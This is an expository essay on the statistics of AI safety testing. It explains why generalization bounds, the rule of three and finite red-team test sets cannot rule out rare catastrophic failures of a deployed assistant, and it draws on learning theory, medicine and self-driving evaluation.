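# Why bounds on expected risk cannot certify against rare catastrophic errors

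## What a bound on expected risk says

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that relates a model's performance on a sample of data to its performance on new data. Its typical result is a generalization bound, a theorem that gives an upper limit on a model's average error on new inputs, based on its error on the sample, the sample size and the desired confidence level. These bounds matter because a system in use usually receives far more inputs than its testers could try.

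Suppose an AI assistant handles 10,000 test requests without a failure, and users send it 100 million requests after release. Its deployment scale, the number of inputs it handles in use, is then ten thousand times the size of the test. Under favourable assumptions, the test result guarantees with 95% confidence only that the 100 million requests will produce at most about 30,000 failures on average.

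### Loss, risk and the sample

A loss is a number that scores how bad a model's output is on one input. The simplest loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, but a developer could also score outputs by money lost or degree of harm. The input distribution describes how likely different inputs are. For example, it might include many requests for recipes and help with tax forms but very few about drug doses. The empirical risk is the average loss over the 10,000 requests in the test, which here is zero. The expected risk, which is the average loss over the whole input distribution, cannot be observed directly. With the 0-or-1 loss, expected risk is the probability that the assistant fails on a request, and multiplying it by 100 million gives the expected number of failures in use.

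"Risk" in this sense is a technical term. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, cautions that it is unrelated to risk in safety engineering, which combines the probability of an event with its severity.

The bounds in this section also require the tester to draw every request independently from the input distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory. It is easy to violate, for example by having a test team write 10,000 requests instead of sampling what the public will send, or by counting 200 rewordings of each of 50 questions as 10,000 independent draws. The theory further assumes that future requests will come from the same distribution as the test requests. Cho (2025), in *Machine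 Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, describes that assumption as "certainly not true in reality" but a reasonable place to start. The calculations below make both assumptions.

Even with perfect sampling, a fairly unreliable assistant might by luck be tested on 10,000 easy requests. The bound therefore comes with a confidence level, written 1 − δ (delta), which is the probability that the tester draws a sample for which the bound holds. At δ = 0.05 the confidence level is 95%, so the procedure gives a false bound for at most one sample in twenty.

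### The bound for one fixed model

Suppose the developer has settled on the model before drawing the test sample, and suppose the loss on any input lies between 0 and some ceiling B. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected risk ≤ empirical risk + B × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of test inputs and ln is the natural logarithm. This is Hoeffding's bound, after the inequality of 1963 from which it follows. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a short derivation. Start with the gap between expected and empirical risk, and exponentiate it, so that large gaps count for enormously more than small ones. Hoeffding's inequality caps the average of this exponentiated gap when the losses are independent and stay between 0 and B. Markov's inequality then applies: a quantity that is never negative exceeds a given level with probability at most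 its average divided by that level. Together, after choosing the best scale for the exponent, these steps show that expected risk exceeds empirical risk by more than s with probability at most exp(−2ns²/B²). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for s gives the added term.

For the assistant, n is 10,000, δ is 0.05 and B is 1, so the added term is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012. The test therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most about 1.2%, which would still allow about 1.2 million failures in 100 million requests. Because of the square root, halving the added term takes four times as many test requests.

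B has the same units as the loss. If the developer scored each output in dollars of harm, with a cap of one million dollars, the same formula would add about 12,000 dollars per request to the average harm observed in the test. If the loss had no upper limit, the formula would give no bound. The usual loss for a language model has this problem, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word), which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) solves this by blending the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over all V tokens in the vocabulary. The loss then cannot exceed log(V/α), which serves as B.

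### The bound when the test finds no failure

Hoeffding's bound is looser than necessary when a test finds no failures. It holds for any failure rate, so it must allow for the large chance fluctuations that occur when a model fails about half the time. A count of rare failures fluctuates much less, and Langford attributes the tighter bounds available near a zero failure rate to this difference in variance.

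The sharper bound takes one line of reasoning. If the assistant fails with probability p on each request, it gets through n independent requests without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about one chance in 22,000, so a clean test makes such a failure rate very hard to believe. For p = 0.0003 it is about one in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to δ and solving for p gives the largest failure probability that a clean test leaves standing at the chosen confidence level:

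failure probability ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n)

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) includes a proof that this solution is exact. Langford uses ln(1/δ)/n, which is slightly looser but easier to use. At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, or about 3, so statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the probability of the event is at most about 3/n.

Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it for surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. Drug regulators require it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule also works for subgroups, provided n is the size of the subgroup. If only 100 of the assistant's 10,000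 test requests concerned medication, the clean result limits the failure probability on such requests to about 3%.

The limit for the test as a whole is 3/10,000, or 0.0003. This is forty times tighter than Hoeffding's bound on the same data, but it still allows about 30,000 failures over 100 million requests.

This number is an upper limit rather than a forecast. A clean test is also consistent with a true failure probability of 0.0001, or zero. The same distinction matters in drug regulation when a side effect first appears after a medicine is on sale. Guidance tells companies to assign it a frequency by the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that the result can overstate how common the effect is. The 95% refers to the random draw of the sample, since the failure probability is fixed, though unknown. It does not mean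 that the failure probability has a 95% chance of lying below 0.0003. If twenty developers each tested an assistant that fails three times in 10,000 requests, about one of them would see a clean test.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% loosens the bound only moderately. The 3 becomes 4.6, and the ceiling over 100 million requests rises from 30,000 failures to 46,000. A single failure in the test has about the same effect, since the exact binomial calculation, which handles any number of observed failures, then gives a 95% limit of roughly 4.7/n.

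Many people report a test result as the average plus or minus two standard deviations, estimated from the test itself. If the test has no failures, the average and the estimated standard deviation are both zero, so the interval has no width, as though the test had proved the model perfect. Langford singles out this case as the dangerous one because developers are trying to build classifiers with error rates close to zero, where this method breaks down. Even when a finite test has no failures, a valid upper bound on the error rate is above zero, and one based only on the n test examples can't be much below 1/n.

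### Models chosen with the help of the data

Both bounds apply to a model fixed before the sample was drawn. Training violates this condition because it searches for a model that does well on the data. If a thousand people each toss a coin ten times, someone will quite likely get ten heads without having a special coin. Similarly, the best score among many candidate models is partly luck. For a finite list of M candidates, the repair is to add up the chances of being fooled by each one, which replaces ln(1/δ) in Hoeffding's bound with ln(M/δ). Alquier describes the logarithm of M as the penalty for learning which candidate is best. This penalty is modest, since picking the best of a million candidates on the 10,000 test requests raises the added term from 0.012 to 0.029.

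A neural network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, can take too many values for counting candidate models to give a useful bound, so theorists replace ln M with another measure of complexity. The classical choice is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models in a class can sort into two groups in every possible way. It depends on the class, not on which model training picks. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead measure how far training has moved from a starting point. The developer chooses a probability distribution P over models, called the prior, before seeing the data. Training produces another distribution Q, the posterior, and the bound applies to a model drawn at random from Q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), which is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on models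 to which P gave little probability.

One of the tightest results of this kind is the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln( ξ(n)/δ ) ] / n

Here r(Q) and R(Q) are the empirical and expected risk, averaged over models drawn from Q. The small kl, kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)), measures the gap between two probabilities. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) states the inequality with a correction ξ(n) between √n and 2 + √(2n), while Langford proves it with the larger value n + 1. Because the inequality holds for every Q at once, the developer may use all the data to choose Q and still rely on the bound. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) contrasts this with a held-out test, which uses up data that could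 have gone into training, and points out that Q may even be the distribution that minimizes the bound.

The complexity term can make the bound much looser. Suppose the prior favours simple models by giving each model a probability of one half raised to the number of bits in its description. A model with a 1,000-bit description then has a KL term of about 693. If it makes no errors on 10,000 training examples, the inequality limits its failure probability to about 6.8%, compared with 0.03% for a model that passes a separate test of the same size. A 1,000-bit description is very short for a neural network, which can have billions of parameters.

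This is why bounds of this family were for a long time vacuous for networks of practical size, meaning that they were no stronger than what was known without any data, such as a failure probability of at most 1. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network that reads handwritten digits, as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts. Non-vacuous bounds for language models followed, through heavy compression. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked with models of a billion parameters and more, trained on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a strong model without restriction, then taught a second model to imitate it while allowing only a handful of trainable numbers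 to differ from the original network, and finally rounded those numbers. The second model's changes were on average almost 15,000 times more compressible than the first's, and it kept 84 to 97% of the first's accuracy. The resulting bounds guarantee an accuracy within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy.

That is an achievement for the theory, though the guarantee applies only to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* makes the same point about an earlier bound for Llama 2, which covered a version with each parameter rounded to two bits, not the model Meta released. Finzi and colleagues likewise bound a rounded and smoothed model. In a typical case, they estimate, its average loss per token could be up to 1.8 above a measured loss of about 2. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

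The assistant's developer can avoid the complexity term by testing on requests that played no part in choosing the model. Zhu and colleagues show that this term then disappears from their own bound, leaving only a Hoeffding-type term. The figure of 0.0003 therefore applies to a network of any size, as long as nobody adjusts the assistant based on the 10,000 results and then tests it on the same requests again.

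### Average, tail and worst case

All of these theorems limit the average loss per request over the whole input distribution. A tail guarantee limits the loss among only the worst outcomes, for instance by bounding conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss within the worst fraction α of cases. A worst-case guarantee limits the largest loss on any input in a stated set, however rare that input is.

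## Why a low average hides which inputs fail and how badly

Models that fail in very different ways can have the same average loss. Take three versions of the assistant, each with an expected risk of 0.001. The scattered model gives a mildly wrong answer, with a loss of 1, on one in every 1,000 requests, at random. The concentrated model has a loss of 1 on every request from one group, such as speakers of a minority language, that makes up 0.1% of users and sends 0.1% of requests, and it never fails for anyone else. The catastrophic model answers perfectly except on one request in a billion, where the loss is a million.

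| | Scattered | Concentrated | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Loss per failure | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected risk | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 tests | 10 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| Expected failures in 100 million requests | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected total loss in 100 million requests | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

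An upper limit on expected risk holds for all three models or for none of them. Even a developer who knew the expected risk exactly could not tell from it which model people were using, though their experiences would differ greatly. Someone who sends the scattered model 100 requests has about a 10% chance of getting a mild error, and asking again will usually fix it. With the concentrated model, 999 people in 1,000 never see a failure, and the remaining person sees one on every request. With the catastrophic model, there is a 10% chance of at least one disaster across all 100 million requests, and otherwise nothing goes wrong.

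Test results help only a little. The scattered and concentrated models each fail about ten of 10,000 tests, and their failure counts follow the same probability distribution, so a developer who records only the losses cannot tell them apart. Reading the failed requests would help if the developer noticed what the concentrated model's failures have in common. The catastrophic model almost always passes all 10,000 tests, so it looks like the best of the three.

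An input's contribution to expected risk is its loss multiplied by its probability, so a sufficiently rare input can have almost any loss without moving the average much. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that a model with low expected risk may do arbitrarily badly on any given input. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, wanted a neural network for safety-critical systems that never underestimates quantities such as a vehicle's braking distance. They rejected the standard bounds on average risk because risk "measures an average cost that does not exclude failures".

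### What the average does limit

Expected risk still restricts how often severe losses can happen. By Markov's inequality, which also served in the derivation of Hoeffding's bound,

probability of a loss of at least t ≤ expected risk / t

If losses are never negative, the probability of a loss of at least t is at most the expected risk divided by t. If such losses were more frequent, they alone would push the average above the expected risk. With an expected risk of 0.001, a loss of a million or more can occur on at most one request in a billion. The catastrophic model reaches this limit, so nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more than the average. A low average can also hide how serious the failures are. If every failure has a loss of 1, a spoiled recipe and a fatal drug dose count the same, and the average doesn't show the proportion of each.

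A similar calculation limits the failure rate for a group of inputs. If a group makes up a share q of all requests, its failures contribute q times its failure rate to the overall average, so its failure rate can be as high as the expected risk divided by q. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the same division in a proof that turns an overall error guarantee into one for subgroups. For an expected risk of 0.001, the limit is 1% for a group that sends a tenth of the requests, 10% for a group that sends a hundredth, and 100% for the group that the concentrated model fails.

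The assistant's clean test limits its overall failure probability to 0.0003. If medication requests are 1% of the total, their failure rate could still be as high as 3%, which is the same limit the rule of three gives for 100 clean medication tests. For any group that makes up less than 0.03% of requests, the limit doesn't rule out failure on every request. Such a group could send almost 30,000 of the 100 million requests, and all of them could fail.

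Finer testing can lower these limits, but only for groups the developer has thought to define. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that sorts inputs into groups in advance and gives an interval for the average loss in each. The interval's width depends on the number of test inputs in the group, and a group with none gets an interval that covers the whole range of possible losses. They also prove that when inputs practically never repeat, as with free-form requests, no method valid for every distribution can in general give intervals for the failure rates of individual inputs that shrink to zero width as the sample grows. If each request appears in the test at most once, a model that fails by chance on any request with probability 0.001 produces the same kind of data as a model that always fails on a fixed, scattered 0.1% of requests.

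Changes in what people ask can also raise the risk. The average loss in use equals the average over the test distribution after each loss is multiplied by how many times as common its input has become. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this identity to handle changing distributions. If no input becomes more than w times as common, expected risk can rise at most w-fold, and it rises by that much if every failing input becomes w times as common.

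Suppose a hospital adopts the assistant, and medication requests rise from 1% to 20% of the total. If the assistant's failures all lie among those requests, the limit on its failure probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.006, and the limit on expected failures over 100 million requests rises from 30,000 to 600,000. Deliberate misuse can produce far larger multipliers. If someone publishes the request that makes the catastrophic model fail, and people send it 1,000 times among the 100 million, the request becomes 10,000 times more common and the average loss rises from 0.001 to 10. For an input that the test distribution could never produce, no finite w exists, and the bound places no limit on the harm.

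### Scoring failures at their true size

A defender of expected risk can reply that the average ignores severity because it counts every failure as 1, and that the developer should instead give a catastrophe a loss that matches its severity. The theory allows this. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of software that reads MRI scans and returns a set of possible diagnoses. Leaving out a stroke that the patient has incurs a loss of 100, while wrongly leaving out "normal" incurs a loss of 0.1. The paper's method chooses sets large enough to keep the average loss below a chosen limit, at a chosen confidence level.

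Scoring by severity makes the average a better guide to decisions but harder to measure. In 99,999 out of 100,000 tests of 10,000 requests each, the catastrophic model would show an average loss of zero. In the remaining test, it would show an average loss of 100. These results average out to the true value of 0.001, but no single test comes close to it in relative terms. The standard error, which is the typical size of chance fluctuations in a test's average, is about 0.3, or more than 300 times the expected risk. For the scattered model, it is about a third of the expected risk.

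The effect on the bound is easy to calculate. Suppose all n tests produce zero loss, and no loss can exceed B. By the rule of three, the probability of any loss above zero is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. Each such loss is at most B, so

expected harm per request ≤ about 3B/n

After a clean test of n requests, no valid method can give a bound on expected harm much below 3B/n, where B is the full loss. Suppose n is 10,000 and a model causes the full loss on three requests in 10,000. Its expected harm is exactly 3B/n, and it passes the test about one time in twenty.

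If the assistant could do up to a million dollars of damage on one request, 10,000 clean tests would not rule out an expected harm of 300 dollars per request, or 30 billion dollars over 100 million requests. The developer would need about three billion clean tests to show that the average harm is at most 0.001 dollars per request, and only then could use Markov's inequality to limit million-dollar losses to one request in a billion.

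More refined bounds still depend on the loss ceiling B. Bates and colleagues compare several bounds, including the empirical Bernstein bound, which adapts to the spread of losses in the sample instead of assuming the worst case. After a clean test the observed spread is zero, but at 95% confidence the bound still includes a term of about 8.6B/n. They also rely on a result by Bentkus that all-or-nothing losses are, up to a small constant factor, the hardest case for a given ceiling. In their simulations, about 10,000 samples were enough to control an average loss of 0.001 without much slack, but those losses could not exceed 1. With a ceiling of a million, the same 10,000 samples would control an average loss of 1,000.

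*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. It imagines a company that judges that one at-fault crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would then do better not to release a car that crashes more than once per 100 million miles. The paper concludes that reasonable confidence requires at least 100 million miles of test driving. A car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing that distance without a crash. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about 300 million miles without a crash.

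The paper's appendix discusses heavy-tailed losses, where rare but very large values can make up much of the average. Hoeffding's bound adds a term proportional to B/√n, where B is the largest possible loss and n is the number of tests, so the number of tests needed for a fixed precision grows with the square of B. Raising the loss assigned to a crash from 1 to 100 million therefore multiplies the required number of test trips by 10¹⁶. For a car that never crashes in testing, the clean-test bound, 3B/n, reduces this factor to 10⁸, which still makes the testing impractical.

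The appendix wrongly puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p trials, where p is the failure probability, at more than 50%. The formula just before it gives e⁻², or about 13.5%. The chance exceeds 50% only for fewer than about 0.69/p trials. The error does not affect the main argument, since a tester who runs far fewer than 1/p trials will still probably see no failures, and Uesato and colleagues went on to search for failures directly instead of waiting for them to appear.

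### Losses without a known ceiling

The bound 3B/n requires the developer to know B. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that without a restriction of this kind, no finite sample yields a useful confidence interval for a mean. Bates and colleagues derive a version for losses. If a method's upper bound on the mean is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean, then that bound must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ.

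The proof mixes in a tiny probability of a huge loss. Suppose that after 10,000 tests with zero loss, the method gives some finite upper bound U. Take a perfectly harmless model and alter it so that one request in a billion causes a loss of (U + 1) × 10⁹. Its expected risk is now U + 1, which is above the bound. But a test of 10,000 requests has a 99.999% chance of missing the altered request, in which case all the losses are zero and the method gives U again. The method is therefore wrong on 99.999% of samples, although it was supposed to be wrong on at most 5%. The same argument works for any finite U, and a larger test does not help, because the bad request can always be made rarer and its loss larger.

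*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for computer systems whose behaviour engineers estimate by repeated simulation. An event with probability τ and value v/τ adds v to the average, however small τ is, and no number of simulations can prove that no such event exists.

The proof assumes only that the developer cannot state a maximum loss in advance. It doesn't require infinite harm, since the altered model's loss is finite in every case. A developer who can state a maximum loss, B, may use 3B/n, but for a system that could cause a disaster, B is the value of everything the disaster could destroy.

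The developer also cannot infer the ceiling from the test results. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that, under the conditions of the 1956 theorem, no sample can give a dependable upper limit on a distribution's variance or on the largest value it can produce. The theorem also covers sequential testing, where the tester decides after each result whether to continue, so choosing when to stop does not avoid the problem. The ceiling has to come from outside the data. For example, a bank could refuse any payment above 100 dollars that the assistant tries to make. If payments were the only way the assistant could do harm, 10,000 tests with no failures would then limit the expected harm to about three cents per request.

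Budde and colleagues prove that a simple procedure gives a valid lower bound on the average of any non-negative quantity with a finite mean. The procedure replaces the largest samples with zero and averages the result. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, it replaces the largest 1.4%. A finite test can therefore show that a model's average harm is at least a certain amount, even when it can't put an upper limit on that harm.

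The average plus or minus two estimated standard deviations doesn't require a ceiling. This interval breaks down after a clean test, but it can also mislead when the results vary. Budde and colleagues tested such intervals on 44 benchmark problems with 1,000 samples each. On ten of them, the 95% intervals contained the true value significantly less than 95% of the time. A related method keeps sampling until the interval is narrow enough, and on its worst problem its intervals contained the true value 72% of the time. Bates and colleagues found that an upper bound based on the normal approximation failed far more often than intended when losses were heavy-tailed.

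Statisticians have responded to the 1956 theorem by adding assumptions. Romano and Wolf assume a known range in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) describes the main alternatives in current use, including a known limit on the variance and a condition on how quickly large values become rare. Bates and colleagues show that a usable upper bound is possible again if the developer knows a limit c on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the losses divided by their mean.

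For rare catastrophes, that last assumption comes close to assuming the answer. If the coefficient of variation is at most c and the expected loss is not zero, then on average at least one request in every 1 + c² must cause a loss. For the catastrophic model, c is about 31,600. A developer who assumes that c is at most 50 is assuming that any harmful model causes a loss at least once in about 2,500 requests on average. Ten thousand clean tests would then seem to show, with more than 95% confidence, that the assistant causes no harm at all.

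## Why failures rarer than one in the sample size go unseen

The formula behind the rule of three also gives the chance that a test of n independent requests misses a failure of probability p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p when p is small. The chance of seeing no failures therefore depends almost entirely on np, the average number of failures in a test of n requests. A test that would show one failure on average shows none about 37% of the time, whether it has 100 requests or 100 million.

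| Failure probability | With n = 10,000 | Chance that the test misses it | Expected failures in 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/n | 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1/n | 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1/(10n) | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1/(100n) | 1 in 1 million | 99% | 100 |

A one-in-a-million failure therefore gets past the assistant's test 99% of the time, and then happens about 100 times in use.

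Many published safety tests are smaller than this one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would give no harmful answers 59% of the time on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts meant to elicit them. On the largest set, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 would give none 81% of the time.

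The chance of seeing a failure in a test of n samples rises smoothly with the failure's probability, and 1/n is just a convenient reference point. The chance is 50% for a failure of probability 0.69/n, 63% at 1/n and 99% at 4.6/n. Even a failure a hundred times rarer than 1/n appears in about one test in a hundred.

The danger arises because users send far more requests than the test contains. A failure much rarer than one in 10,000 will probably escape the assistant's test, and a failure much more common than one in 100 million will probably occur in use, so a failure well between those rates will probably do both. The worst case is a failure with a probability of about one in 11 million, which has a 99.9% chance of escaping the test and then occurring at least once in use. If users sent only 10,000 requests, the same number as in the test, the chance of this happening would be at most 25%,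 whatever the failure's probability.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the failure rate in testing by the expected number of queries. This is reasonable for failures common enough to show up in the test. But if the test finds no failures, the estimate is zero for any number of queries.

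Larger tests have the same problem at lower failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) evaluated language models up to 100,000 times on questions built from templates. When a majority vote among eight attempts decided each answer, nine combinations of model and template produced no failures, so the paper could not estimate their failure rates. "Five nines" means success 99.999% of the time, or one failure in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this level of reliability with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 evaluations without a failure.

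All these figures assume independent draws, but families of prompts built from the same template are not independent. The standard correction divides the sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. If the assistant's 10,000 requests came in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 5,300 independent requests. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation. Sampling several answers to each prompt also makes the effective sample smaller than the raw count. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, one of Kaur's examples, reports problems on four of 328 prompts, with five responses sampled for each. Those 1,640 responses cover only 328 inputs, so a failure that depends on the prompt can easily go unseen if it affects fewer than about one prompt in 300.

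### Two models with the same test results

Better analysis of the same results cannot get around this limit. Suppose a flawed assistant behaves exactly like a flawless one except on a fraction p of requests, where it always fails, and the tester doesn't know which requests those are. If both assistants receive the same 10,000 requests, there is a probability of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ that none of the requests triggers the failure and the two assistants give identical answers. Any procedure that uses only those requests and answers, whether it is a statistical formula, a panel of experts or another AI model, must then reach the same verdict on both.

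This limits every rule for approving a model. If p is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 requests includes one from the region only about 1% of the time, so a rule's chances of approving the two assistants can differ by at most about one percentage point. A rule that approves the flawless assistant 95% of the time also approves the flawed copy at least 94% of the time. A rule strict enough to approve the flawed copy at most 5% of the time can approve the flawless assistant at most about 6% of the time, which makes it useless in practice.

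Statisticians call this kind of reasoning Le Cam's two-point method. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses it to prove a lower bound on the error of any risk estimate based on independent test samples. For at least one of two such models, the average error is at least a quarter of the difference between their risks, multiplied by the chance that no test sample falls in the region.

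A clean test is therefore weak evidence that the assistant is flawless, since the flawed copy is 99% as likely to produce the same result. A developer who thought the two equally likely before the test should now put the probability of the flawless one at about 50.25%. A single failure would rule out the flawless assistant. Kaur makes a similar calculation for two models that both fail, one half as often as the other. With at most 100,000 independent tests, a clean result cannot double the odds in favour of the better model unless the worse one fails more than about 1.4 times in 100,000.

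Anyone who wants more confidence than this needs other information, such as a prior belief about how often such systems fail. Warning signs can also help, because a real flawed model may show milder errors or unusual activity inside the network even when all its answers pass.

More tests also help, but the number needed grows in proportion to 1/p. The developer needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure. To show with 95% confidence that 100 million requests will produce at most one failure on average, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, three times the number of requests.

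### The floor under learning bounds

Generalization bounds rely on the same kind of sample, so they have the same limit. The PAC-Bayes-kl inequality makes it easy to see. When the model has no errors on its training data, the left side of the inequality, kl(0‖R), equals −ln(1 − R), and solving for the expected risk gives

expected risk ≤ 1 − exp( −[ KL(Q‖P) + ln(ξ(n)/δ) ] / n )

In the most favourable case, the complexity term KL(Q‖P) is zero. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and ξ(n) = 2√n, as in the version Alquier gives, the remaining logarithm is about 8.3, so the bound can get no lower than about 0.0008. Any real learning raises the bound. A complexity term of 1,000 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) raises it to about 0.10.

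Sharper proofs could lower the floor only a little. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* studies a general theorem that yields many well-known PAC-Bayes bounds. It shows that, for any given data set, no bound from that theorem can be lower than the formula above with ξ(n) removed. With no errors and a complexity term of zero, that formula becomes 1 − δ^(1/n), the limit behind the rule of three, which is 0.0003 for the assistant. In the paper's experiments with very small data sets, the sharpest test-set bound gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds.

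The lowest error rate that the PAC-Bayes-kl bound can certify falls no faster than the number of training examples grows. If the complexity term were zero, a model would have to make no errors on about 12 million training examples for the bound to reach one in a million. With a complexity term of 1,000 nats, it would have to make no errors on about a billion.

### Why training can leave rare cases to chance

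A model with a weak bound may still handle rare inputs correctly, even though nobody could prove it from the sample. But Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that no learning algorithm can achieve this in every situation, even with unlimited computing power. Their proof puts most of the probability on one easy input and spreads the rest thinly over many rare ones.

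Suppose 97.5% of requests are the same easy question. A thousand yes-or-no questions share the remaining 2.5% equally, so each has a probability of one in 40,000. A coin toss decided the correct answer to each of them, so knowing some answers doesn't help with the others. A developer trains an assistant on 10,000 requests with correct answers. About 250 of these are rare questions, but because of repeats they cover only about 220 of the thousand. Even if the assistant answers every training request correctly, it can only guess on the other 780 rare questions. It would get about 390 of them wrong, and those questions make up roughly 1% of all requests.

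The coin tosses are only a device for the proof. If an algorithm gets half of the unseen questions wrong on average over all possible answer keys, then at least one particular answer key must be that bad for it or worse. From this Ehrenfeucht and colleagues derive a minimum sample size. Suppose an algorithm must achieve a failure probability of at most ε (for ε up to 1/8) with 99% confidence, whatever the input distribution and the correct answers. It then needs at least

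(V − 1) / (32ε)

examples, where V is the VC dimension of the class of models that could be the right one. Here V − 1 is the number of rare questions. With a thousand of them and 10,000 examples, no algorithm can guarantee a failure probability below about 0.3%.

Questions with a probability near 1/n add the most to the expected failure rate. A question adds to the failure rate only if it is missing from the training data and then comes up in use, so its expected contribution is proportional to p(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is its probability. This is largest when p is about 1/n, since more common questions usually appear in training and rarer ones seldom come up later. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote an earlier bound of this form. For every algorithm, there is a situation in which a perfect model exists but the expected failure probability is at least about (V − 1)/(2en), where e is about 2.718. The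 situation has V − 1 rare questions, each with probability 1/n. Training misses each one with probability about 1/e, and the algorithm then guesses wrong half the time. For a thousand questions and 10,000 examples, the bound is about 1.8%.

Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some algorithm could always match their lower bound up to a constant factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) gave such an algorithm for the case where a perfect model exists. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) applies the construction behind the lower bound to a harder case, where the best available model may itself make errors. In this version, a single flip of a slightly biased coin fixes each rare point's label, so seeing the same point again gives no further evidence.

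The construction is a worst case. Real questions about medicines follow patterns, and a model that has learned some pharmacology will often do better than a coin toss on a combination of drugs it has never seen. But we have to assume that such patterns exist and that the model has learned the right ones, because the number of training examples doesn't establish either.

### Estimating the probability of what did not appear

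One objection is that statisticians routinely estimate how much a sample has missed. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds of outcome that did not appear in the sample. The standard estimate of it is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It divides the number of kinds that appeared exactly once by the sample size.

Suppose a tester sorts 20 requests by topic and finds nine about recipes, five about tax, three about travel, and one each about chess, poetry and wills. Three topics appeared exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next request is on a new topic is 3/20, or 15%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) explains the estimator by setting aside each request in turn and checking whether its topic appears among the other 19. It doesn't for three of the 20 requests, the ones whose topics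 appeared only once. Averaged over all possible samples, the estimator equals the expected missing mass of a sample with one fewer request.

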